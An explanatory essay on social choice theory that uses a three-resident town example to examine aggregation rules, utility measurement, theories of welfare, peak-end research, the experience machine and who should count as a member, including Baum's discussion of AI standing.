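# Whose mental states should count when a society ranks its options

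## From many minds to one ranking

Social choice theory is the study of procedures that turn the votes, preferences, judgments or welfare of many individuals into one result for the group. In *Social Choice Theory*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List calls it a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory. He traces the subject from Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black in the twentieth. Much of this work concerns how a procedure gets from what everyone wants to a result. Before that, someone has to settle the messier question of whose wants, feelings or opinions go into the procedure, and which of them. Philosophers and economists have settled it in very different ways.

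### Three residents and an empty building

A town owns an empty building. It can open a clinic there (option A), fit the place out as rehearsal rooms for musicians (B) or plant an indoor garden (C). Three people live close enough to care. Ana sees a doctor most months, Ben plays the trumpet in a flat with thin walls, and Chloe has two small children and no outdoor space. They rank the options like this:

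| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

A *utility* is a number that measures how good an option is for one person, on whatever account of "good for" is in use. If the account is pleasure, Ana's utility for the clinic measures how pleasant her life would be with a clinic next door. If the account is getting what one wants, it measures how far the clinic gives her what she wants. A *profile*, such as the table above, lists every counted person's utilities or rankings over the same options. The town needs a *social ordering*, a single ranking of the options from best to worst for the society as a whole. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns a profile into a social ordering.

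In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow set two conditions for an ordering. It must be able to compare any two options, and it must be consistent across pairs: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The obvious procedure, a majority vote on each pair, fails the second condition here. Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A, so the town's "ranking" runs in a circle. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Arrow thought there was a real case in the American Congress of his day, which was choosing between no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

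Giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third avoids the circle, but every option then scores six. A three-way tie counts as an ordering, but it does not help the town choose.

*Welfarism* is the view that the social ordering should depend only on how well off each person is. A welfarist council that knew how well off Ana, Ben and Chloe would be under each option would need no other facts to rank the options. If a donor had left the building to the town for medical use, or the last mayor had promised it to the musicians, that would matter only insofar as it made somebody better or worse off. Welfarism does not specify which people count or what being well off consists in. It also does not require adding up welfare, so a council that considered only the worst-off resident could be welfarist too.

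### What the numbers mean

We can write Ana's ranking as 3, 2, 1 or as 100, 99, 0. On an *ordinal* scale these mean the same thing, because only the order matters. So it makes no sense to add ordinal utilities, because switching from one set of numbers to the other would change the town's totals even though nothing about Ana had changed.

On a *cardinal* scale, the sizes of the differences between options are meaningful as well as their order. Such a scale can show that the difference between the garden and the rehearsal rooms matters more to Ana than the difference between the rehearsal rooms and the clinic. The usual method for constructing one comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s derived it from choices between lotteries.

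Suppose a commuter likes the train best, the bus second and walking least. If we set her utility at 1 for the train and 0 for walking, we can find her utility for the bus by offering her a choice between the bus for certain and a gamble that yields the train with probability *p* and a walk otherwise. She takes the gamble when *p* is high and the bus when *p* is low, and at some point in between she is indifferent. If that point is *p* = 0.8, her utility for the bus is 0.8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for every option and every gamble if her choices meet four conditions. She can compare any two gambles, and her comparisons are consistent. No outcome is so good or so bad that every chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, in the same proportion, never reverses her preference between them.

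The choice of 1 for the train and 0 for walking was arbitrary. If we multiply all the commuter's numbers by 40 and add 10, walking becomes 10, the bus 42 and the train 50, but the numbers still predict the same choices. The bus also still lies four fifths of the way from walking to the train. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, and just as 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, "twice as good" has no meaning on this scale. The scale also gives no way to compare one commuter's unit with another's, which we would need to do before adding across people. A more cautious commuter would require a higher *p*, and so get a higher number for the bus, even if she found buses no more pleasant. It is open to dispute whether a number that reflects her attitude to risk is also the right measure of her good.

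### From sums of pleasure to lists of preferences

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) was an early proposal to add up pleasures and pains across people. It takes pleasure and the avoidance of pain as the legislator's ends and explains how to measure them. The value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Judging the act that causes it also involves the chance that more pleasure will follow, the chance that pain will not, and the number of people affected. The legislator adds up the act's pleasures for one person and subtracts the pains, does the same for everyone else whose interests the act affects, and then combines the results for the whole community. Bentham did not expect legislators to do this before every decision, but he wanted them to keep the method in view and thought their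 judgments would be more exact the closer they came to it.

Economists adopted Bentham's account. William Stanley Jevons wrote in *The theory of political economy* that anyone estimating pleasure and pain as magnitudes must "undoubtedly accept" it, and he copied out the first four of Bentham's circumstances. Francis Ysidro Edgeworth expressed the account mathematically in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879). He defined the greatest possible happiness as the largest value of a triple sum, ∫∫∫ dp dt dn, over degrees of pleasure, moments of time and sentient individuals. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice, and he took as an axiom that these increments are equal for all pleasures and persons.

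Edgeworth then asked who should get what. Suppose everyone starts with just enough to reach the zero point of happiness, and a planner hands out the remaining wealth in small portions. The first portion goes to somebody with the highest capacity for pleasure, meaning a person who gets more pleasure from the same means. The next goes to another person of that capacity, since a second portion adds less than a first. In time these people gain so little from one more portion that it does more good in the next group down. The end result is equal shares for people of equal capacity and larger shares for those with more. (In a famine even unequals get equal shares, because no refinement of pleasure makes up for starvation.)

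Edgeworth admitted that nobody could precisely measure people's capacity for pleasure, and that some applications of his calculus relied on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences in it. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he imagined a machine that would register the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment, but he had no such machine. He still used supposed differences of capacity to find a utilitarian ground for the privileges "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex". According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), his system uses the apparent neutrality of science to justify existing hierarchies. That charge seems fair, because his weights already reflected the ranks of Victorian society, so even a faultless calculus could reproduce them.

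In the 1930s many economists stopped adding up different people's satisfaction, after Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. They relied instead on each person's ranking of the options, which requires no such comparison. They could still call a change an improvement if it made someone better off and nobody worse off. Arrow illustrates the limits of this standard with a tax on a single commodity. Abolishing the tax and suitably redistributing income can leave everybody better off, but many redistributions would do that, and the standard gives no way to choose among them. Nicholas Kaldor proposed preferring one state to another if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never did. Tibor Scitovszky showed that this test could favour each of two states over the other. Abram Bergson had suggested in 1938 that economists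 write their value judgments openly into a "social welfare function" and work from there.

Arrow gave the problem its current form in the 1950 article and in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Each person ranks complete social states by any standard they like. A social state specifies who has which goods, who does which work, and what the community does together, including putting up statues of famous men. Arrow's "social welfare function" is an aggregation rule that assigns a social ordering to each set of individual orderings, using only those orderings. He proved that no such rule meets all of a short list of conditions that look reasonable.

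### Decisions before the first sum

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) sets out three decisions that a procedure of this sort requires. *Standing* is who belongs to the group, *measurement* is how to find out each member's values, and *aggregation* is how to combine them. Baum was writing about machines designed to act on a society's ethical views, but he notes that anyone who designs a social choice process faces the same decisions. The scheme also fits Bentham's procedure, in which members contribute pleasures rather than ethical views, so standing here means having one's states or views included in the profile.

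The example of the three residents, whose points came out level, shows how much standing matters. If the council counts only people who have lived in the town for five years, and Chloe has not, the rehearsal rooms win with five points from Ana and Ben, against four for the clinic and three for the garden. If the council leaves out Ana instead, the garden wins, and if it leaves out Ben, the clinic wins. In each case the winner is the option that the missing person ranked last.

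On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The yearly rates run from minus 6 per cent, at which a later benefit counts for more than the same benefit now, to infinity, at which the later benefit counts for nothing. Some of the variation comes from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how the studies measured discounting. The council could therefore estimate that an indoor garden that needs ten years to grow is very valuable or worthless to the same residents, depending on which study's method it copied.

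In another of Baum's cases, an environmentalist drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would go fast, while a car that learned from a questionnaire about how she ought to drive would save energy. Baum treats these as two ways of measuring her ethics. They look more like measurements of two different things, what she does and what she believes she should do, and no improvement in technique would make them agree. The list should therefore include the prior decision about which of a person's states to measure, which the word "measurement" tends to hide.

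Arrow faced the same question and separated a person's *tastes*, which concern his own consumption, from his *values*, which add his standards of fairness or of envy. He based his function on values, whereas Bergson had used tastes, and he remarked that markets respond only to tastes. He doubted that anyone could draw the line sharply, since enjoying a neighbour's lawn is psychologically very close to enjoying one's own. He did not dispute the feeling that some preferences concern matters that are none of a person's business and ought not to count, but he insisted that deciding which ones "is itself a value judgment".

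The ranking can also depend on which options are listed. Arrow describes a club of three voters that elects an officer by points, from four for first place down to one for fourth. Two members rank the candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and the third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. Candidate *x* wins with ten points to eight for *z*. If *y*, whom every voter placed below *x*, drops out, the same method gives a tie between *x* and *z*. A rule that used strength of preference might do better. It might also break the deadlock over the building if Ana and Ben only slightly preferred B to C while Chloe cared a great deal about C. But somebody would have to measure how strong each person's preferences are and compare them between people.

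Baum argues that a society can use a procedure to decide who counts, but only with the members, measure and rule the procedure already has. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. An aggregation rule needs a profile to work on, and there is no profile until somebody has decided which people to include and what to record about each.

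The starting point matters partly because different reasonable starting points can lead to different results. Suppose five shopkeepers across the street want a say. The three residents may keep them out if only residents vote on admitting them, but the shopkeepers can vote themselves in if all eight people vote. Either way, a majority of the voters can approve the list they started with. Baum points out that trusting the crowd because crowds choose well does not help, since "well" needs a standard, and taking that standard from the crowd would be circular.

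Baum concludes that giving people a say in decisions that affect them offers only weak support for building machines this way, because the designers still impose their own ethical views. His argument supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. He grants that such a procedure may reduce how much they impose, and a reduction can be worth having. For example, a council that names three residents and a points rule has not thereby picked the clinic. How much the council has decided in advance depends on how much the result would change under other lists, measures and rules it could have defended equally well.

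## Feelings, preferences, life satisfaction and moral views

Ben's row in the town's profile ranks the rehearsal rooms first because he wants them most. If the council had instead tracked his mood hour by hour, it might have found that he would be happiest with the garden, because practising mostly frustrates him. If it had asked how his life is going as a whole, he would have thought of his career. The rooms would help that most, followed by the clinic, where a doctor could treat his bad shoulder. If it had asked what the town ought to do, he might have put the clinic first and the rehearsal rooms last, because few of his neighbours play an instrument and all of them get ill.

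Suppose Ana's and Chloe's rankings come out the same whichever question the council asks. If the council scores the rankings by points as before, everything turns on what it records about Ben (A is the clinic, B the rehearsal rooms and C the garden):

| What the council records about Ben | His ranking | Points for A, B, C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he wants | B, C, A | 6, 6, 6 | Three-way tie |
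| How he feels | C, B, A | 6, 5, 7 | Garden |
| How he judges his life | B, A, C | 7, 6, 5 | Clinic |
| What he thinks the town ought to do | A, C, B | 8, 4, 6 | Clinic |

Feelings, wants and judgements of one's life each correspond to a theory of what makes a life good for the person living it. On a *mental-state account*, a life is good for someone insofar as it feels good to them. Hedonism, the version Bentham held, counts only pleasure and pain. On a *preference account*, a life is good for someone insofar as the world is the way they want it to be. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, mentions a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. Hunger makes the two weeks feel worse, but he is getting what he wants.

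On a *life-satisfaction account*, a life is good for someone insofar as they approve of it when they consider it as a whole. A retired lawyer may enjoy nearly all her days, and get the holidays and dinners she wants, and still think she wasted her life by not becoming a painter. (A preference theorist can reply that she also wanted to paint and never did, so this gap is narrower than the monk's.)

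A *moral view* is an opinion on an ethical question, not on what is good for the person who holds it. Ben can think that the town ought to build the clinic even though it would do him no good, and he may be right. A council that records his moral view therefore learns nothing directly about his welfare.

### Adding up moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished two meanings of "utility". *Decision utility* is the value of an option that an observer infers from a person's choices, like the commuter's 0.8 for the bus. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an experience feels while it is happening, summed over time, which is closer to what Bentham meant. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. The left one gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is as willing to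 use it as the other. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility, and an economist could not detect that difference from a record of his choices alone.

To get from moments to a total, they start with *instant utility*, a rating of how good or bad a person feels right now. It might come from a dial that the person turns, or from a beeper that prompts reports during the day, which is a rough version of the machine Edgeworth imagined. The total for an episode that lasts from time 0 to time *T* is

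∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the rating at time *t*, and *v* converts ratings into amounts that we can add. A higher rating never gives a lower *v*, and a neutral rating gives zero.

Kahneman and his co-authors derive the formula from three main assumptions. First, adding a stretch of neutral feeling does not change the total. Second, improving any moment never lowers the total. Third, replacing one stretch of an episode with a better one improves the whole episode, whatever comes before or after. If equal steps on the rating scale also stand for equal changes in feeling, *v* drops out and the total is simply the area under the curve. An evening with ten minutes of pleasure and fifty of boredom then has a positive total only if the pleasure is, on average, more than five times as far above neutral as the boredom is below it.

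Since only the time spent at each level of feeling matters, the order of the moments makes no difference. A life that rises from misery to contentment gets the same score as one with the same moments in reverse order, which many people find hard to accept. Kahneman and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a person makes a choice at a particular date and gives next week more weight than next year, whereas adding up the moments of an episode doesn't require judging them from any particular date.

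The argument depends mostly on the assumption about swapping stretches, which looks false at first. Whether a long walk makes a better afternoon than a book depends on whether you played tennis all morning. Kahneman and his co-authors answer that the morning's effect will show up in how the walk feels, so the ratings already include it. This is true only if the ratings capture everything relevant. *Back to Kahneman* argues that it may be hard to find stretches of life that meet this condition and are also independent of the other stretches we might combine them with. The scale must also mean the same thing throughout, and Kahneman and his co-authors concede that it probably does not when we compare a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

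Their formula is for cases where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that feelings are what should count. They do not claim that experienced utility is the whole of a person's good.

### Remembered pain and lived pain

People do not always choose what felt best, so the council cannot simply ask for their choices and do without the dials. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) found a simple example in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Each of 32 male students put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, he put the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and kept it there for 30 more, while the experimenter warmed the water by about one degree without telling him. Half the students did the short trial first. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a second run, without a dial for reporting discomfort,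 24 of 37 did.

The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, so nobody trying to minimise pain would choose it. This conclusion relies only on the idea that extra pain cannot improve a total, which is weaker than the disputed assumption about swapping stretches.

The students' choices fit the *peak-end rule*, in which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. For the 21 students who felt clear relief as the water warmed, the dial stood at about 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If we treat 8.5 as the worst moment, the peak-end average falls from 8.5 in the short trial to about 6.5 in the long one, even though the extra half-minute added about 190 point-seconds of discomfort, assuming the dial fell evenly. Of these 21 students, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief. Most of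 the students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge when choosing, and one muttered after comparing the two, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. These patients found the final minutes less painful than the others did (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated the total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53 per cent of them returned for another colonoscopy, against 48 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. It is statistically significant only after adjustment for the patients' history,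 the reason for the examination and what the doctors found, and even then the plausible increase in the odds of returning ranges from 2 to 96 per cent. The trial is good evidence that the extra minutes changed patients' memories, but only weak evidence that they made patients more likely to return.

People remember more than the peak and the end of an experience. In the same trial, patients' overall ratings followed their average pain (a correlation of 0.56) more closely than their worst pain (0.44) or their final pain (0.33). Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results and found a large peak-end effect (a correlation of 0.58), but the average predicted overall ratings about as well. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the peak-end effect weakens after three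 to seven weeks, and that people's ratings of whole days do reflect how long each part lasted. There is firmer evidence that people looking back on a single episode hardly take its length into account. In an earlier group of colonoscopy patients, whose examinations took between 4 and 69 minutes, the correlation between length and overall rating was 0.03.

A hospital that tried to minimise remembered pain would therefore have a reason to add mild pain to its procedures. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) presented this as a moral problem for doctors. Perrett (1999) replied in *Preferring more pain to less* that it poses no serious dilemma. Asking patients does not settle the question, because their answers may depend on when they are asked. Kahneman and colleagues noted in their report of the cold-water experiment that few people would agree beforehand to extra pain for the sake of a better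 memory, but most people who had been through both versions would choose the longer one. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage (2025) argues that doctors fail to respect their patients' autonomy if they keep quiet about the extra minutes for fear that knowing would spoil the effect.

The extra minutes could still raise total experienced utility, because the total also includes dread of the next examination and the experience of dying of a cancer that a second colonoscopy would have caught. Whether they raise or lower it depends on how long a period we count.

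Kahneman and colleagues thought that experiments like these undermine one argument for leaving people's choices alone, which is that people know what is good for them. They saw better arguments in the value of freedom and the risk that those with power to coerce will abuse it.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that feelings are not all that matters. Scientists offer you a tank in which electrodes will give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You pick the programme in advance, and once you are inside you will think that it is all really happening. Other people can plug in as well, so you need not stay out to look after them. We can set out the argument like this:

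1. If only feelings matter to how good a life is for the person living it, then a life in the machine would be better for you than an ordinary life, because it would feel better.
2. Most people, thinking only of themselves, would refuse to plug in.
3. Their refusal is good evidence that the machine would not be better for them.
4. So something besides feelings matters to how good a life is for the person living it.

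Nozick suggested that we want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person and to be in contact with reality.

Hedonists usually attack the third premise. The man with the toasters shows that a person's choices can be a poor guide to what is good for him. Someone might refuse the machine because they expect it to break down, dislike the thought of electrodes, or have a *status quo bias*, a tendency to favour whatever they already have.

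Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along, by mistake, and could now go back to their real lives. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. When they were told nothing about the real life, 46 per cent chose to stay, and when they were told they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did. If people cared most about contact with reality, far more of them should have chosen to leave. But status quo bias is a reason to stay, so it cannot explain why about half the students would give up the only life they knew for a real one they knew nothing about. Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), asked about a stranger who had already spent half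 his life in a machine and half outside it, and a slim majority thought the machine would be better for him. With the bias reduced, people seem to be divided, which greatly weakens an argument that starts from what most people would refuse.

The experience machine is also a problem for life-satisfaction accounts. Inside the tank, you would believe you had written novels and made friends, and you would approve of your life. L. W. Sumner responded in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) by counting a person's satisfaction only if it is informed and autonomous.

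### Wishes that come true in secret

Preference accounts handle the experience machine easily, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by merely believing that she has written one. But on these accounts a wish is satisfied whenever the world matches it, even if the person never finds out, and this creates a problem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger and wanting them to recover. The stranger recovers long after Parfit has forgotten them, and he never hears of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Tomasik gives the example of people who want nature to stay untouched even if nobody is there to see it.

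A preference theorist can respond by counting only wishes about one's own life. This resolves the case of the stranger, but leaves the case of a husband who never suspects that his wife is deceiving him. He wants a faithful wife, and that is surely a wish about his own life. Anyone who thinks he is worse off has to accept that something can be bad for a person without affecting how he feels. The theorist could also require that the person know the wish has come true. But then a woman who dies an hour before she would have heard that her missing son is alive gains nothing from his survival, though it was what she wanted most.

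Some people, such as addicts, want things they do not enjoy. Tomasik replies that most of them wish they did not have the craving, and that this further wish can count against it. Wishes for someone else's harm raise the separate question of whether a society should count them at all.

### Opinions about everybody's good

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's *personal preferences*, which guide most of daily life and usually favour oneself, one's family and one's friends, from their *ethical preferences*, which they have when they take an impartial view. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi found the impartial view by asking how you would rank the options if you had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. In this scheme, a person's ethical preferences are their judgement of how the options rank when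 everyone's personal preferences are added up.

Harsanyi also proved that a social ordering ranks options by a sum of individual utilities under two assumptions. The first is that the social ordering and each person's ordering of gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The second is that the social ordering agrees with the individuals whenever they all agree. The proof does not depend on what the individual orderings represent. Harsanyi took them to be preferences, while Greaves takes them to rank the options by what is better for each person. If they were people's ethical preferences, the theorem would still give a sum, but the utilities in it would represent moral opinions.

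Opinions and welfare are combined differently. If three people guess that a jar holds 100, 110 and 120 beans, we average their guesses rather than add them, because all three are evidence about the same quantity. We also give a careful guess more weight than a careless one. We add people's welfare, because each person's welfare is a separate part of the total, and a person's pain does not count for less if she is badly informed.

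Suppose the clinic would raise Ana's welfare by 9 and Ben's and Chloe's by 1 each, while the garden would raise Ana's by 2 and theirs by 3 each. The clinic does more good, by 11 to 8. But Ben and Chloe do not realise how ill Ana is and think the clinic would raise her welfare by only 3, so they conclude that the garden does more good, by 8 to 5. If all three vote for the option they think does more good, the garden wins by two to one. Health services face a similar difficulty when they decide whether to judge how bad an illness is by asking patients who have it or members of the public who imagine having it.

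Tomasik is willing to add up moral beliefs. He imagines a universe containing only Chris, who believes he has a duty to build domino towers, and Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent them. He holds that if Dorothy's belief is twice as strong, it is best to prevent the towers. This has some appeal if you think nothing matters except what somebody cares about. But it treats the strength of a conviction as if it measured what the believer stands to lose, and it would give stubborn people more weight than open-minded ones.

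### Counting a child twice

A similar problem arises within families. Suppose the clinic is worth 5 to Ana, and the garden is worth 1 to Chloe and 3 to her two children taken together. Ben gains nothing either way. The clinic wins on total welfare by 5 to 4. Now suppose the council counts what Chloe wants instead of her welfare, and she cares about her children's good as much as her own. Her score for the garden rises to 1 + 3 = 4, the children's scores still total 3, and the garden wins by 7 to 5. The council has counted the children's welfare twice. If their father and two grandparents feel as Chloe does, the council counts the children's welfare five times, and an orphan with the same needs gets a fifth as much weight.

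The effect can compound when people care about each other's whole utility. If each member of a couple has 1 unit of good of their own and adds half of the other's utility to it, then each person's utility *u* satisfies *u* = 1 + *u*/2, so *u* = 2. Their total is 4, the same as for four single people with 1 unit each.

The council could avoid double counting by entering only what is good for Chloe herself. Or it could leave the children out and rely on her preferences to cover them, but then their weight would depend on how much their mother cares. If Chloe feels happier when her children are happy, counting her happiness is not double counting, because it is a further good feeling and belongs in the sum on a mental-state account. Her concern for the children for their own sake should be left out, because their welfare is already included. If the council only asks her how much she wants the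 garden, it gets a single number that combines her own happiness with that concern.

Ben's moral view causes the same problem. He put the clinic first because his neighbours need it, but Ana's ranking already reflected her need, which is partly why the clinic scored eight.

### What the word "experiences" commits one to

Ranking a society's options only by its members' experiences implies that nothing can make a life better or worse for a person unless it changes how that life feels. Two lives that feel the same from the inside are then equally good. On this view, a husband who never discovers that he is being deceived has lost nothing, and a machine that simulates better experiences would make its user better off. The ranking would also leave out any being that wants things but feels nothing. Moral views would matter only through how it feels to hold them or to see others ignore them.

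The proposal does not require hedonism, since one could value awe for more than its pleasantness. Like welfarism in general, it does not require adding up welfare across people. It also leaves open whether to count experiences as they are lived or as they are later remembered, when the two differ.

Preference theorists deny that only feelings can affect a person's welfare. So do defenders of *objective-list accounts*, who hold that things like knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Life-satisfaction theorists agree that welfare depends on a state of mind, but they think it depends on how a person judges her life as a whole rather than on the sum of her feelings from moment to moment. Those who want a society to follow its members' moral views reject the more basic assumption that the ranking must depend on how well off people are.

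## Who counts as a member

Chloe's two children, a six-year-old and a baby, live as close to the empty building as she does, but neither has a row in the town's profile. The council could add them by recording how good each option would be for each child, or by asking each child what the town ought to do. The second method would get an answer only from the six-year-old.

Standing can mean having your welfare counted or having your moral views counted. A baby or a cow can have the first kind without the second, because both can feel cold or pleased without holding moral views. A council can also count the moral views of a retired judge from another town, even though its decision doesn't affect her welfare. A machine that reasoned well about ethics but felt nothing could have only this second kind of standing.

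Elections don't distinguish between votes cast for the voter's own good and votes cast for what she thinks is right, and they leave out infants, who can't vote on either basis. Baum points out that utilitarians who add up welfare face much the same question about whom to include. A car designed to take future generations into account might save fuel whether its aim is to follow people's views or to promote their welfare, so the choice of whom to include can matter more than the choice between those two aims.

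### Four tests and six hard cases

Citizenship is the most familiar test for membership. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini lists three principles that philosophers have proposed for democracies, which would give a say to everyone a decision affects, everyone subject to it, or everyone who shares a national, social or cultural affinity. Citizenship roughly combines the last two, since most citizens live under the same laws and think of themselves as one people. But a foreigner can live under a country's laws for thirty years without a vote, and some citizens keep theirs decades after moving abroad.

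If members are the people a decision affects, the membership changes with each decision. In Stockholm, only city residents voted in a local referendum on charging drivers to enter the city. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* recalls the complaint that suburban commuters should have voted too. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?*, he thinks people should have power over the decisions that affect them, and more power the more a decision affects them.

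*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It helps explain what "affected" means. A quarry changes a hillside, but on a mental-state account nothing is good or bad for the hillside, because it isn't sentient. The fourth test is the capacity to judge what ought to be done, and most countries use age as a proxy for it.

| | Citizen? | Affected? | Sentient? | Able to judge? |
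|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young children | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreigners | No | Often | Yes | Yes, if adult |
| Future people | Not yet | Yes | They will be | They will be |
| Cattle | No | Yes | Almost certainly | No |
| People with violent aims | Usually | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Possible conscious machines | No | If they can fare well or badly | Unknown | Perhaps |

Children fail only the test of judgement, which is a reason to leave out their moral views but not to ignore their welfare. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen. He thinks excluding them may do little harm as long as their parents have standing, though their weight would then depend, as with Chloe's two, on how much their parents care. Leaving out the young can also change the result on questions where they disagree with their elders, such as gay rights, which is a reason to ask teenagers,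 who do have views.

Adult foreigners meet every test of membership except citizenship. One defence of excluding them is that a government acts for its own people, much as a lawyer acts for a client. But a lawyer can ignore the other side's losses without denying that they are bad. Similarly, a council that counts only the town's residents can rank the options by what is best for the town, but it has no grounds for calling the top option the best overall.

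Future people are easy to overlook because nobody can ask them what they want. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Baum replies that people yet to be born could vastly outnumber the living, since the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. Counting them is difficult because the profile must include each member's utility for every option, and a woman who will be born only if the town builds homes has no obvious utility for the option in which it doesn't. Baum raises a similar case about "posthumans", people whom technology has greatly enhanced. If only present humans count and most of them dislike the idea, posthumans may never exist. He suggests that society could weigh posthumans' desire to exist against that dislike, but they will have this desire only if they come to exist.

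The test of sentience may not give a clear yes or no for animals. Baum describes sentience as declining gradually across the animal kingdom, with inconclusive research on fish and some evidence of anxiety in crayfish. Whether animals count matters most clearly on farms. A robot that learned how to treat livestock from the farm's managers might be harsher than the farmhands it replaced, while one that also learned from the animals might treat them better, or might even set them free.

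People with violent aims pass the first three tests, and many of them reason well. Baum compares excluding them to the way some democracies take the vote from convicted felons, and he warns that ideas of who is mad or unfit have changed greatly over time. Even if excluding them is right, it should apply only to their views, because they feel pain as much as anyone else does.

Baum cites a proposal by the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard to give legal standing to any AI with complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. Baum thinks moral standing should, if anything, require less, because it does not involve functioning in a court. Welfare needs a different test, because a machine could negotiate well for a group without feeling anything, or suffer without being able to say so. Baum also reports Roman Yampolskiy's view that nobody should build machines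 that merit standing. That would avoid the problem but forgo whatever good such machines could do.

### Who votes on who votes

If the town cannot agree on these tests and votes on them, the result can depend on who votes, as the earlier case of admitting the shopkeepers showed. Holding another vote to decide who may take part in the first raises the same question about the second vote, and so on without end. Political philosophers call the question of who should have a say in which decisions the *boundary problem*.

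Disputes over who counts as a member arise in actual politics. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, a settlement of the conflict in Northern Ireland, went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the British government represented the people of Great Britain. As Arrhenius explains, an old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded either boundary as arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, because people who believe in majority rule can still disagree about who should be included in the vote.

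Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle who counts as a member, because a method of group decision-making presupposes a group. Robert Dahl came to a similar conclusion. Arrhenius disagrees. He distinguishes democracy as a decision method, such as holding a referendum, from democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. We can use the ideal to judge who ought to vote without first holding a vote on the question, just as a utilitarian can judge a voting system by its effects on welfare.

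This seems right but incomplete. The regress shows that voting cannot be the only source of a group's authority, but a good argument about who should belong can still stop the regress. But people who reject the ideal behind that argument will also reject the boundary it supports, so the disagreement shifts from who belongs to what makes power fair.

Another problem with the test of who is affected is that the answer depends on the agenda. People across the river may have nothing at stake if the council can choose only a clinic, rehearsal rooms or a garden, but they do if somebody proposes a tannery. We could include everyone whom any possible proposal might affect, but that would exclude almost nobody from any decision. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that we should settle at the same time who decides, which issues they may decide, and where and to whom their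 decisions apply. For instance, the council could exclude the people across the river on the condition that it may not consider tanneries.

### The price of a ton of carbon dioxide

Governments face a version of this choice when they put a price on climate damage. The *social cost of carbon* is an estimate, in money, of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Suppose a regulation costs $30 for each ton of emissions it prevents, and a ton does $100 of harm worldwide, of which $10 falls inside the country. Using the same climate science and the same costs, an analyst finds a gain of $70 a ton if she counts everyone and a loss of $20 a ton if she counts only people in the country.

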